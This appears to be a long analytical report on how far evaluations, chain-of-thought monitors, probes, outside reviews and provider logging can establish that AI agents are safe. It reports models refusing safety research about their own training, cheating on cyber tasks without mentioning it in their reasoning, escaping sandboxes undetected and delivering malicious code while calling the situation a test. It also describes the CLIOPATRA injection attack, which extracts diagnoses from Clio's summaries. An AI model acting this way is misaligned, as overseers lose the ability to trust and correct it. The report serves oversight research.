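Evaluation awareness matters just as much when a test finds no misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The study varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, the model's freedom to act and whether the research threatened to replace the model, and found no confirmed case of sabotage in four models.

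Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research. Their stated reasons included concerns about the direction of the research and about involvement in their own training. A refusal can obstruct legitimate work, but it is at least visible. However, a run that ends in refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task if it had accepted it.

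The Opus preview mentioned testing unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell test scenarios from real use when prompted. The researchers had worked to make the tests realistic, and when they validated the set-up, none of the models could reliably distinguish the transcripts from real deployment data. These results are compatible if the test environment was convincing but some scenarios were not.

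Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs with no sabotage. If the model refused the task in 400 and suspected a test in 45% of the other 600, only 330 runs show what it does when it accepts the work and suspects nothing. The 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate in those conditions is then about 0.9%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 runs. If the model suspected a test whenever sabotage would have been worthwhile, the runs would provide no bound. UK AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success. The evaluation is therefore good evidence against frequent, indiscriminate sabotage but much weaker evidence about selective sabotage.

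### Treating a real situation as a test

An agent can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. If it thinks the people around it are simulated, it may see no reason to be careful, and the test can then overstate the risk. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead become careful, which makes the test understate the risk.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the second problem. In 89% of AISI's runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. It might have been more careful on the real internet. But its actions also broke the instructions for the simulated exercise, and Mythos 5 shows that a model can describe a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that nothing is real. This seems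 right, though the rate of bad behaviour in such a test is still a poor predictor of the rate in use.

Sometimes people lead an agent to mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the four incidents where its tests were wrongly connected to the internet, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's written principles for Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test, but add that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

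The confusion also occurs outside cybersecurity exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. At the same rate, the online shop's agent would treat about 15 of its 2,000 sessions a year as simulated. Most of these mistakes would probably be harmless, but the shop can easily make them more likely by using invented-looking customer names in its live database or leaving the word "test" in the name of a live server. It should label live systems clearly and state prohibitions outright. Since Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even a direct prohibition, the shop also needs permissions that limit the damage when an agent mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

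### Does observing real use solve the problem?

Monitoring an agent's real work removes the need to build a convincing imitation of it. Evaluations built from production conversations have part of this advantage, but records of real use also include the real tools and consequences. Evidence from real use has changed expert assessments. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR thought Anthropic had weakened its case by relying on artificial scenarios without deeply analysing evaluation awareness, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

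In September, however, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents occurred during tests but involved real systems, and they exposed behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from earlier assessments.

An agent may suspect a test even in real use. It may notice that software is checking its commands, or mistake an unusual but genuine request for a planted one. Its good behaviour then shows how it acts when it suspects it is being tested or watched. If the agent rarely had an opportunity to cause a major incident, weeks without one are also weak evidence of how it would act given the opportunity.

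The shop could create the missing opportunities by planting harmless tests in live sessions, such as a fake payment credential that the agent doesn't need. Such a test would be much harder to recognise among thousands of real sessions than in a laboratory. But if the agent learns that live sessions contain fakes, it has more reason to think a real credential is fake. A cautious agent would then leave both alone, while one that reasons like Mythos 5 might use the real credential and say it was part of the test. The shop should try this first where it can reverse the agent's actions, and count any use of the fake credential as a failure, whatever the agent says it believed.

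## What can reasoning, internal evidence and outside review add?

If the online shop's agent refunds $80 instead of $60, its actions may look the same whether it misread the order, misunderstood the policy or overpaid on purpose. The cause matters because only a deliberate overpayment suggests that the agent might also misbehave in situations nobody has checked. The shop can look for the cause in the agent's written reasoning, and the model's developer can look inside the model. Outside reviewers can examine evidence that the developer keeps from the shop. If none of this settles whether the agent would cause a certain harm, the shop can still ask whether the agent is capable of causing it.

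### What a monitor can learn from the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, and it can distinguish two agents that act identically. After 1,000 clean runs, the shop still saw a 5.3% probability that its agent was conditional, meaning that it misbehaves only when unwatched. If a conditional agent wrote down its plan to wait in 1% of its sessions, and the shop's monitor noticed half of these remarks, the agent would have only an 8% chance of getting through another 500 sessions without a noticed remark. Getting through them would lower the probability that it was conditional to about 0.5%. If conditional agents never wrote the plan down, the probability would stay at 5.3%.

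How much a monitor learns therefore depends on how much the agent writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. It measures this with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change one thing in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behaviour changed.
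- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as code that cheats its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

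OpenAI reports the results as g-mean², which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score treats misses and false alarms alike, so a monitor with 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity gets 0.79, as does one with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The shop could hardly use the first, because it would flag a fifth of the clean sessions.

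In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. Asking the agent afterwards whether it had done "something sketchy" also helped, mainly because the reasoning it wrote before replying revealed much more than the reply itself. In one test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the reasoning revealed very little.

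OpenAI attributes the good results to training that rewards only the final answer, which gives these models no incentive to disguise their reasoning. Monitorability hardly changed in two large training runs, although OpenAI does not rule out a decline in longer ones. Developers can also remove this condition by grading the reasoning too. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists exposing the chain of thought to "grading pressure quite a lot" among the disclosures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can improve its score by writing more innocent reasoning without changing its behaviour.

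### Misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the reasoning

A year after OpenAI's study, the evidence is less encouraging. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. This weakens the hope that difficult misbehaviour would require written planning that a monitor could read. A long attack on a well-defended network may still require such planning, but issuing a wrongful refund takes far less than 40 minutes' thought, so a model may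 not need to write anything down to plan it.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This shows that models can do it, but AISI gave no figure for how often they do in real use.

A third experiment tested monitors given only an agent's actions. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can access and do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An organisation that sees only its agent's actions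 should therefore expect its detection rate to fall with newer models, even if its monitor stays the same.

Models also misbehave without mentioning it in their reasoning when nobody has asked them to hide anything. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Every model that AISI checked tried to break the rules in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system it was running on. The models' reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than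 half the time.

AISI does not conclude that the models were hiding something, since some may have misunderstood the rules. Whatever the cause, a monitor cannot detect cheating from reasoning that doesn't mention it. A chain of thought with no plan to cheat is therefore only weak evidence in an agent's favour, even though a written plan is strong evidence against it. Many reviewers cannot read the reasoning at all. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of its analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning, and only about a third of the public sessions in SWE-chat include any reasoning.

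This source of evidence could also disappear. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The experts disagreed about whether developers will move to "latent reasoning", in which a model works through a problem in its internal state without producing readable text.

### Measurements inside the model

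Internal evidence could reveal some of what monitors miss when a model reasons without writing its reasoning down. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to score a property of a reply, such as how deceptive it is. To fit the weights, researchers need replies that they already know to be honest or deceptive. The method assumes that real deception produces activations similar to those in the deceptive examples.

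*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, false alarms would outnumber real cases if fewer than 1% of replies were deceptive, so a probe is more useful as a first filter than as a final judgement. OpenAI uses probes this way to monitor its internal traffic.

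Probes can also detect events inside a model that don't appear in its output. In another study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, a probe showed that a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning. A reader of the final answer would see only that the model had complied.

A probe shows that an internal pattern accompanies a behaviour, but not that the pattern causes it. To test for a cause, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace or remove part of the model's internal activity and check whether the behaviour changes. They can also compare the model before and after safety training. If a pattern linked to refusals appears only afterwards, the training probably created it. That supports a developer's claim that the training had an effect, but provides no evidence that the training removed every tendency the developer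 wanted to remove.

These methods have had little validation. In a blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and those with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. The better teams had both the tools and the data, so the data may explain part of the difference. A more ambitious technique, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to break internal activity down into readable features. In several studies it did worse than simple probes, and in one it did worse than a random baseline. Researchers can score all these exercises because they know the right answer in advance, which they wouldn't for a hidden objective that arose by accident.

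### Does internal evidence close the gap in regulation?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence that behavioural testing cannot supply. Tests work well for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but they cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. This argument is sound, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem on indistinguishable agents supports it.

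To show how widespread the problem is, Seth and Sankarapu compile an inventory of 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are included for comparison, among them a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each entry, they compare the access an evaluator would need with the access evaluators usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Of the seven entries they discuss in detail, they rate California's SB-53 red, meaning that evaluators lack the necessary access, and five amber, meaning that special access arrangements could close the gap. They rate Singapore's testing framework between green and amber.

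The inventory is weaker than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect their own view of what evaluators should be able to obtain. They also rate the Council of Europe's AI convention and the OECD's recommendation amber, although they code both as accepting evidence that requires only behavioural access, which evaluators already have. The amber rating must come from a judgement about what the broader safety claims would need. The inventory therefore shows that regulators rarely specify what evidence would support a claim, but not that 17 instruments require proof that a model has no hidden objective.

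To address this, they propose a voluntary pilot. A developer claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. It supports the claim with a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after training. An independent verifier repeats all three on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed, and publishes the result even if the findings don't replicate.

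The pilot would make internal evidence much easier to check, but it would not verify the claims that prompted the pilot. It accepts only claims that the verifier can settle on a set of test cases, which includes the claim that an agent refuses weapons requests but not the claim that it has no hidden objective. All three kinds of evidence might also correctly identify the mechanism behind refusals but miss a rule that switches it off in circumstances the test cases never include.

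The accuracy requirement is also less strict than it appears. The probe must reach an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 95% of the time. If the scores for positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that only just qualifies would miss half of the positive examples when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the negative ones. Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu consider the simpler tests feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on the largest models is still not feasible in secure hardware.

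The paper takes seriously the objection that the pilot could replace one kind of overconfidence with another, and says that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Governments could reasonably do that now. The paper's simplest recommendation, that laws should treat "this model refuses these requests" and "this model has no hidden objective" as different kinds of claim, does not depend on the pilot.

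### Relying on what an agent cannot do

The shop does not need to trust an agent to avoid a harm it cannot cause. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay out a refund, whatever its disposition. The shop can test the access rules directly, as it can with a refund cap, and the results still hold if the model changes, as long as the rules stay the same and the new model cannot get around them.

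One success proves that an agent can do a task, but it is harder to establish that an agent can't, because a failure shows only that it did not succeed with those tools in those attempts. Testers also have to assume that the agent was trying, because an agent that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would look less capable than it is.

Even without sandbagging, a model can become too capable for the tests to measure its limits. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices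 in open-ended research. That judgement rests partly on weaknesses that testers observed, which a later model may not share. On the MirrorCode benchmark, where an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, METR (2026) found that agents could already complete tasks that would take people weeks.

Developers have run into the same limit. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, which made the company less sure of its "low" risk rating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An organisation that relies on an agent's lack of skill therefore needs new evidence for every model, and that evidence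 is likely to become harder to get each time.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One of the most detailed public arguments that a company's models are safe depends mostly on limits to what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the catastrophic risk from misalignment in a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Others are that the models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered, and that if they did, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The argument about undiscovered misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models.

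Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

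Agreeing with the rating while rejecting much of the support for it may seem odd, but a simple calculation shows how both can be reasonable. The probability of a catastrophe is

P(model could cause it) × P(it would try, if it could) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

Suppose the evidence limits the first probability to 1% but limits each of the other two only to 50%. The product is then at most 0.25%, which might count as low. If a later model raises the first probability to 40%, the limit on the product rises to 10%, even though the evidence about alignment and monitoring is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but METR's conclusion has the same weakness, because it will expire when models become capable enough.

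Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but could not search Anthropic's records for incidents the company had missed. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which affected its conclusions. The published review is critical of the report, but a veto gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism even if the company never uses it.

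The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, however carefully they read it. Outside review helped by telling the public that the withheld examples were unfavourable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of how much weaker the monitoring was.

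Giving reviewers original records can reveal more than giving them a finished report. Anthropic found its fourth unauthorised-access incident only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

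### Assessing models that nobody outside has used

A model that a company uses only internally has no public record, so outsiders cannot apply the shop's methods to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. Because the assessment covers a period instead of a product launch, a company cannot avoid scrutiny by leaving its strongest model unreleased.

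In October, METR set out an approach to future risk assessments in which evaluators see private evidence and the company may remove non-public information from what they publish. In return, METR may disclose that the company removed something and whether any finding depended heavily on it. This lets readers who cannot see the evidence tell how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get much deeper access, similar to an employee's. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, office space, and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. It also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares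 in the company they assess. But evaluators still depend on the company for access, which it could withdraw.

METR's two November publications show what deeper access can achieve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR followed its October rule and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had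 several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to weigh it.

Better access does not guarantee a confident answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. If evaluators have to rely on judgement and the public cannot see what they judged, other researchers cannot correct their mistakes or turn their methods into standards.

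The online shop can learn from these reviews whether independent experts consider a model's developer careful, and whether anyone has seen signs of severe misalignment. The reviews are about catastrophes, mostly involving agents inside the developer's own systems, so they provide almost no evidence about how often the shop's agent will issue a wrong refund.

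## How much can a provider observe without exposing its customers?

At 2,000 sessions a year, the online shop would see a fault that affects one session in 10,000 about once every five years. The model's developer might see it within an afternoon, because thousands of other companies use the same model. But to find it, the developer would have to examine its customers' transcripts, which contain source code, staff conversations, and shoppers' names and addresses.

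### Who can see the shop's transcripts

What the developer can see depends mostly on how the shop bought the agent.

| How the shop runs the agent | Who holds the transcripts | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own product | The developer, and often the shop | Whole sessions, unless the contract prevents it |
| Through the developer's programming interface | The developer for a limited time, and the shop if it keeps logs | Separate requests and replies |
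| Through the interface, with zero data retention | The shop, if it keeps logs | Results of automated checks |
| Through a cloud company that operates the model | The cloud company, the shop or both | Usually very little |
| With open weights, on the shop's own machines | The shop | Nothing |

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or replies after processing a request. With open weights, the shop downloads the model, so the developer sees nothing the shop does with it and learns of a failure only if somebody reports it.

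Buyers could easily misread the cloud row. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry or through Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, a different service on the same cloud, Amazon is the processor. Google Cloud offers Claude under both arrangements.

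An agent may also send data to companies that are not in the table. OpenAI warns that when a model calls an outside tool server, that server's own retention policy applies. A zero retention agreement with the developer therefore doesn't cover any of the shop's data that the agent sends to such a server.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Whether a provider may store a transcript, whether its staff may read it and whether the provider may train on it are separate questions, and customers can infer little about the others from a promise about one.

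By default, OpenAI logs what customers send through its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may include prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on this data unless the customer opts in. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but zero retention is not available for every feature. For example, it does not cover OpenAI's endpoint for agents, which stores an agent's working data until the customer deletes it. Whatever the agreement, OpenAI also retains images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

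OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from individual customers for specific models after giving written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content its classifiers flag. A milder arrangement stores the content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it.

Anthropic's zero retention agreements also have exceptions for meeting legal duties and combating misuse, and the company always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* went further, requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability on every platform that offers them. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them for specific reasons, such as an automated flag. A log that the reviewers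 cannot alter records each access.

The rule did not last for large customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead previewed a monitoring system on August 19 that preserves zero retention. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers store the data themselves, and restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers until that system was ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). The public beta began in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's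 *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### The safety case for keeping transcripts

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record cannot detect repeated attempts by the same customer. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

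Similar reasoning applies when no user intends harm, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents shared. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that keeps going after its user tells it to stop, which a monitor can recognise only if it still has the instruction to stop.

This is a good argument for storing transcripts, but the shop should not expect much from it. Anthropic's new system looks for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and a wrong refund doesn't look like any of these.

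Thirty days is also too short to keep records of problems that are discovered late. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access seven months late, and would probably never have found it if it had deleted its own test transcripts after thirty days. Similarly, the provider could delete its records before anyone notices a delayed fault such as the shop's rounding error, leaving only the shop's own logs to trace it.

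### The privacy case against it

Employees write to an agent much as they talk to a colleague, and the transcript preserves their mistakes and half-formed questions. An employer that collected transcripts to check the agent could also use them to rank staff. Transcripts can also expose trade secrets, because a coding agent may read files that turn out to be unrelated to the eventual fix. If a shop uses an agent, its customers have no say in what is recorded. Someone who asked for a refund may appear in a file that the agent opens months later, and never learn that a model provider stored a copy.

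Some regulated companies have told Anthropic that their rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at an AI company could not read them without breaking the law or a contract. Adding another company that stores sensitive data can also require them to notify every client and rewrite contracts.

European data protection law turns several of these objections into general principles. Purpose limitation means collecting personal data for stated purposes and not reusing it for incompatible ones. A company that keeps logs to catch wrong refunds should not use them to measure how fast its employees type. Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. A reviewer checking a refund needs the order, the amount and the rule that applied, but rarely the buyer's address. Storage limitation means deleting personal data once the purpose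 no longer requires it.

These principles fit monitoring for known failures quite well, but they fit the search for unknown failures badly because nobody can say in advance which details will matter. An engineer who follows the advice to log the inputs of every decision, including those that went well, will collect personal data that turns out to be useless. The shop can reduce this conflict by replacing names with codes, storing the key separately, and keeping versions and permissions, which are rarely personal, for longer than conversation text.

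### Summaries in place of transcripts

Anthropic's Clio was an early attempt to learn from conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a pipeline that works roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. The shop's session might become "fix a tax error in refund code".
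2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and an algorithm groups the ones that lie close together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks each summary and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
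6. The system sorts the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in it had broken the rules. It exposed gaps in Anthropic's other monitors too. For example, they tended to miss sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it.

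For safety investigations, however, Anthropic switches off two of the privacy layers by keeping the small groups and skipping the final check. It also lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts, since it could not otherwise act against an individual offender. Even these runs exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, each of the three institutions received group summaries and counts from about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff also reviewed every group by hand before sharing it. The pilot left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so an agent that the shop had built on the API would not appear in this data.

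The summaries can also be wrong. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Its partners first tested their questions on the public WildChat collection, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

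### Why dropping small groups hides rare failures

A summary of one person's conversation is still about that person, even if it omits their name. Tamkin and colleagues raise the same concern about a village of 100 people or a business of 15, because one summary can expose everyone in it. Requiring each summary to cover conversations from many separate accounts makes it much harder to link the summary to a particular person.

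The same rule removes the failures that a safety researcher most wants to find. Suppose the system discards any group of fewer than 50 conversations, and the sample contains 250,000. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times and be discarded. Even a failure that occurs once in 5,000 conversations would be kept only if the algorithm put every case in the same group. That is unlikely if the algorithm groups by topic, because a wrong refund is about the same topic as a correct one.

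The requirement for separate accounts hides more failures. If a fault in the shop's set-up caused 500 wrong refunds, the system would drop them all because they came from one account, however large the group was. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare but consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. If the minimum number of conversations also rose to 500, a failure would have to occur in at least one in 500 conversations to appear in the results from the same sample.

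Readers can sometimes infer what suppression is meant to hide. In an example from Anthropic, a group of 100 conversations has 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so a reader can work out that the one missing conversation had high frustration. Anthropic counts this inference as a privacy harm only if it helps to expose someone.

### What summaries and redacted transcripts still reveal

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and used its minimum group size to attack it. They gave it 1,000 real WildChat conversations and one invented medical conversation, which was the target. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis.

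If the system requires at least 50 conversations in a group, the attacker submits 49 that mention the target's age, gender and symptom and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the patient's disease. The system drops the group if it contains only those 49. If the target's conversation joins them, the system keeps the group, and the published summary may reveal the diagnosis.

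When Clio ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack found the diagnosis for 39 of 100 targets, compared with 22 for guessing from the known facts alone. The attack found more diagnoses when Clio ran on other models, reaching 81 with Qwen models. A more cautious version named a disease only when it found one in a matching summary. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version found the diagnosis for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even among 100,000 conversations, it was right every time it named a disease.

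Across four families of models, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which this attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its reasons were that age and gender are common facts and that the summaries contained no names. Adding random noise to a similar system made the attack's guesses much less reliable, but noise also makes the summaries less useful.

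The result of a smaller test is more worrying for coding agents. Annamalai and colleagues planted 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret access key, and recovered the key from 56 of them. The requests asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it easier to extract.

Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and get past human review. Sampling is a real obstacle because if a study includes 1% of all conversations, the target's has only a 1% chance of being included, whatever the attacker plants. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the pilot's summaries. They identified no users, but linked one group to a popular open-source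 project.

That audit is good evidence that people who only read the published summaries will learn little about individuals, but weaker evidence about people who can influence a study. Anthropic discusses outsiders who plant conversations without knowing a study's question, and researchers who try to shape its design. Annamalai and colleagues point out that a researcher or an acquaintance could both know the design and plant conversations.

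Redacted transcripts have a similar weakness, since ordinary details can identify someone when combined. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and a transcript without names shows that the writer manages a warehouse (one employee in 50), works nights (one in 10) and recently returned from long leave (one in 20). If these facts are independent, they fit about one person. Anthropic uses draft European guidelines to test whether its published data isolates one person's record, links to other records about them, or allows specific inferences about them. This transcript would fail at least the first test.

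Automatic redaction does not reliably remove such details. In the *CLIOPATRA* experiments, a small Claude model was told to leave out personally identifiable information, but its summaries of single conversations still included the user's gender in 53% of cases and the disease in 49%. An agent's transcript is harder to clean than a chat because it may also contain file paths, error messages and whole documents that the agent opened.

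### Monitoring without handing over the transcripts

Providers now offer several compromises, which a company can combine.

| Approach | Who can read the content | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of each request, with nothing stored | No person at the provider | A request that looks harmful by itself | It misses patterns across requests |
| Automated review of data in the customer's own storage | The customer's staff | Patterns across that customer's requests | Someone at the customer has to act on the alert |
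| Release of flagged sessions with the customer's approval | The provider's reviewers, for those sessions only | False alarms and the causes of failures | The customer chooses what to release |

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing both use the second approach. In Anthropic's version, the customer stores prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this data. When they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert, and the customer's security team looks up the relevant sessions. Pogorelec notes that the alert contains neither prompts nor replies. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

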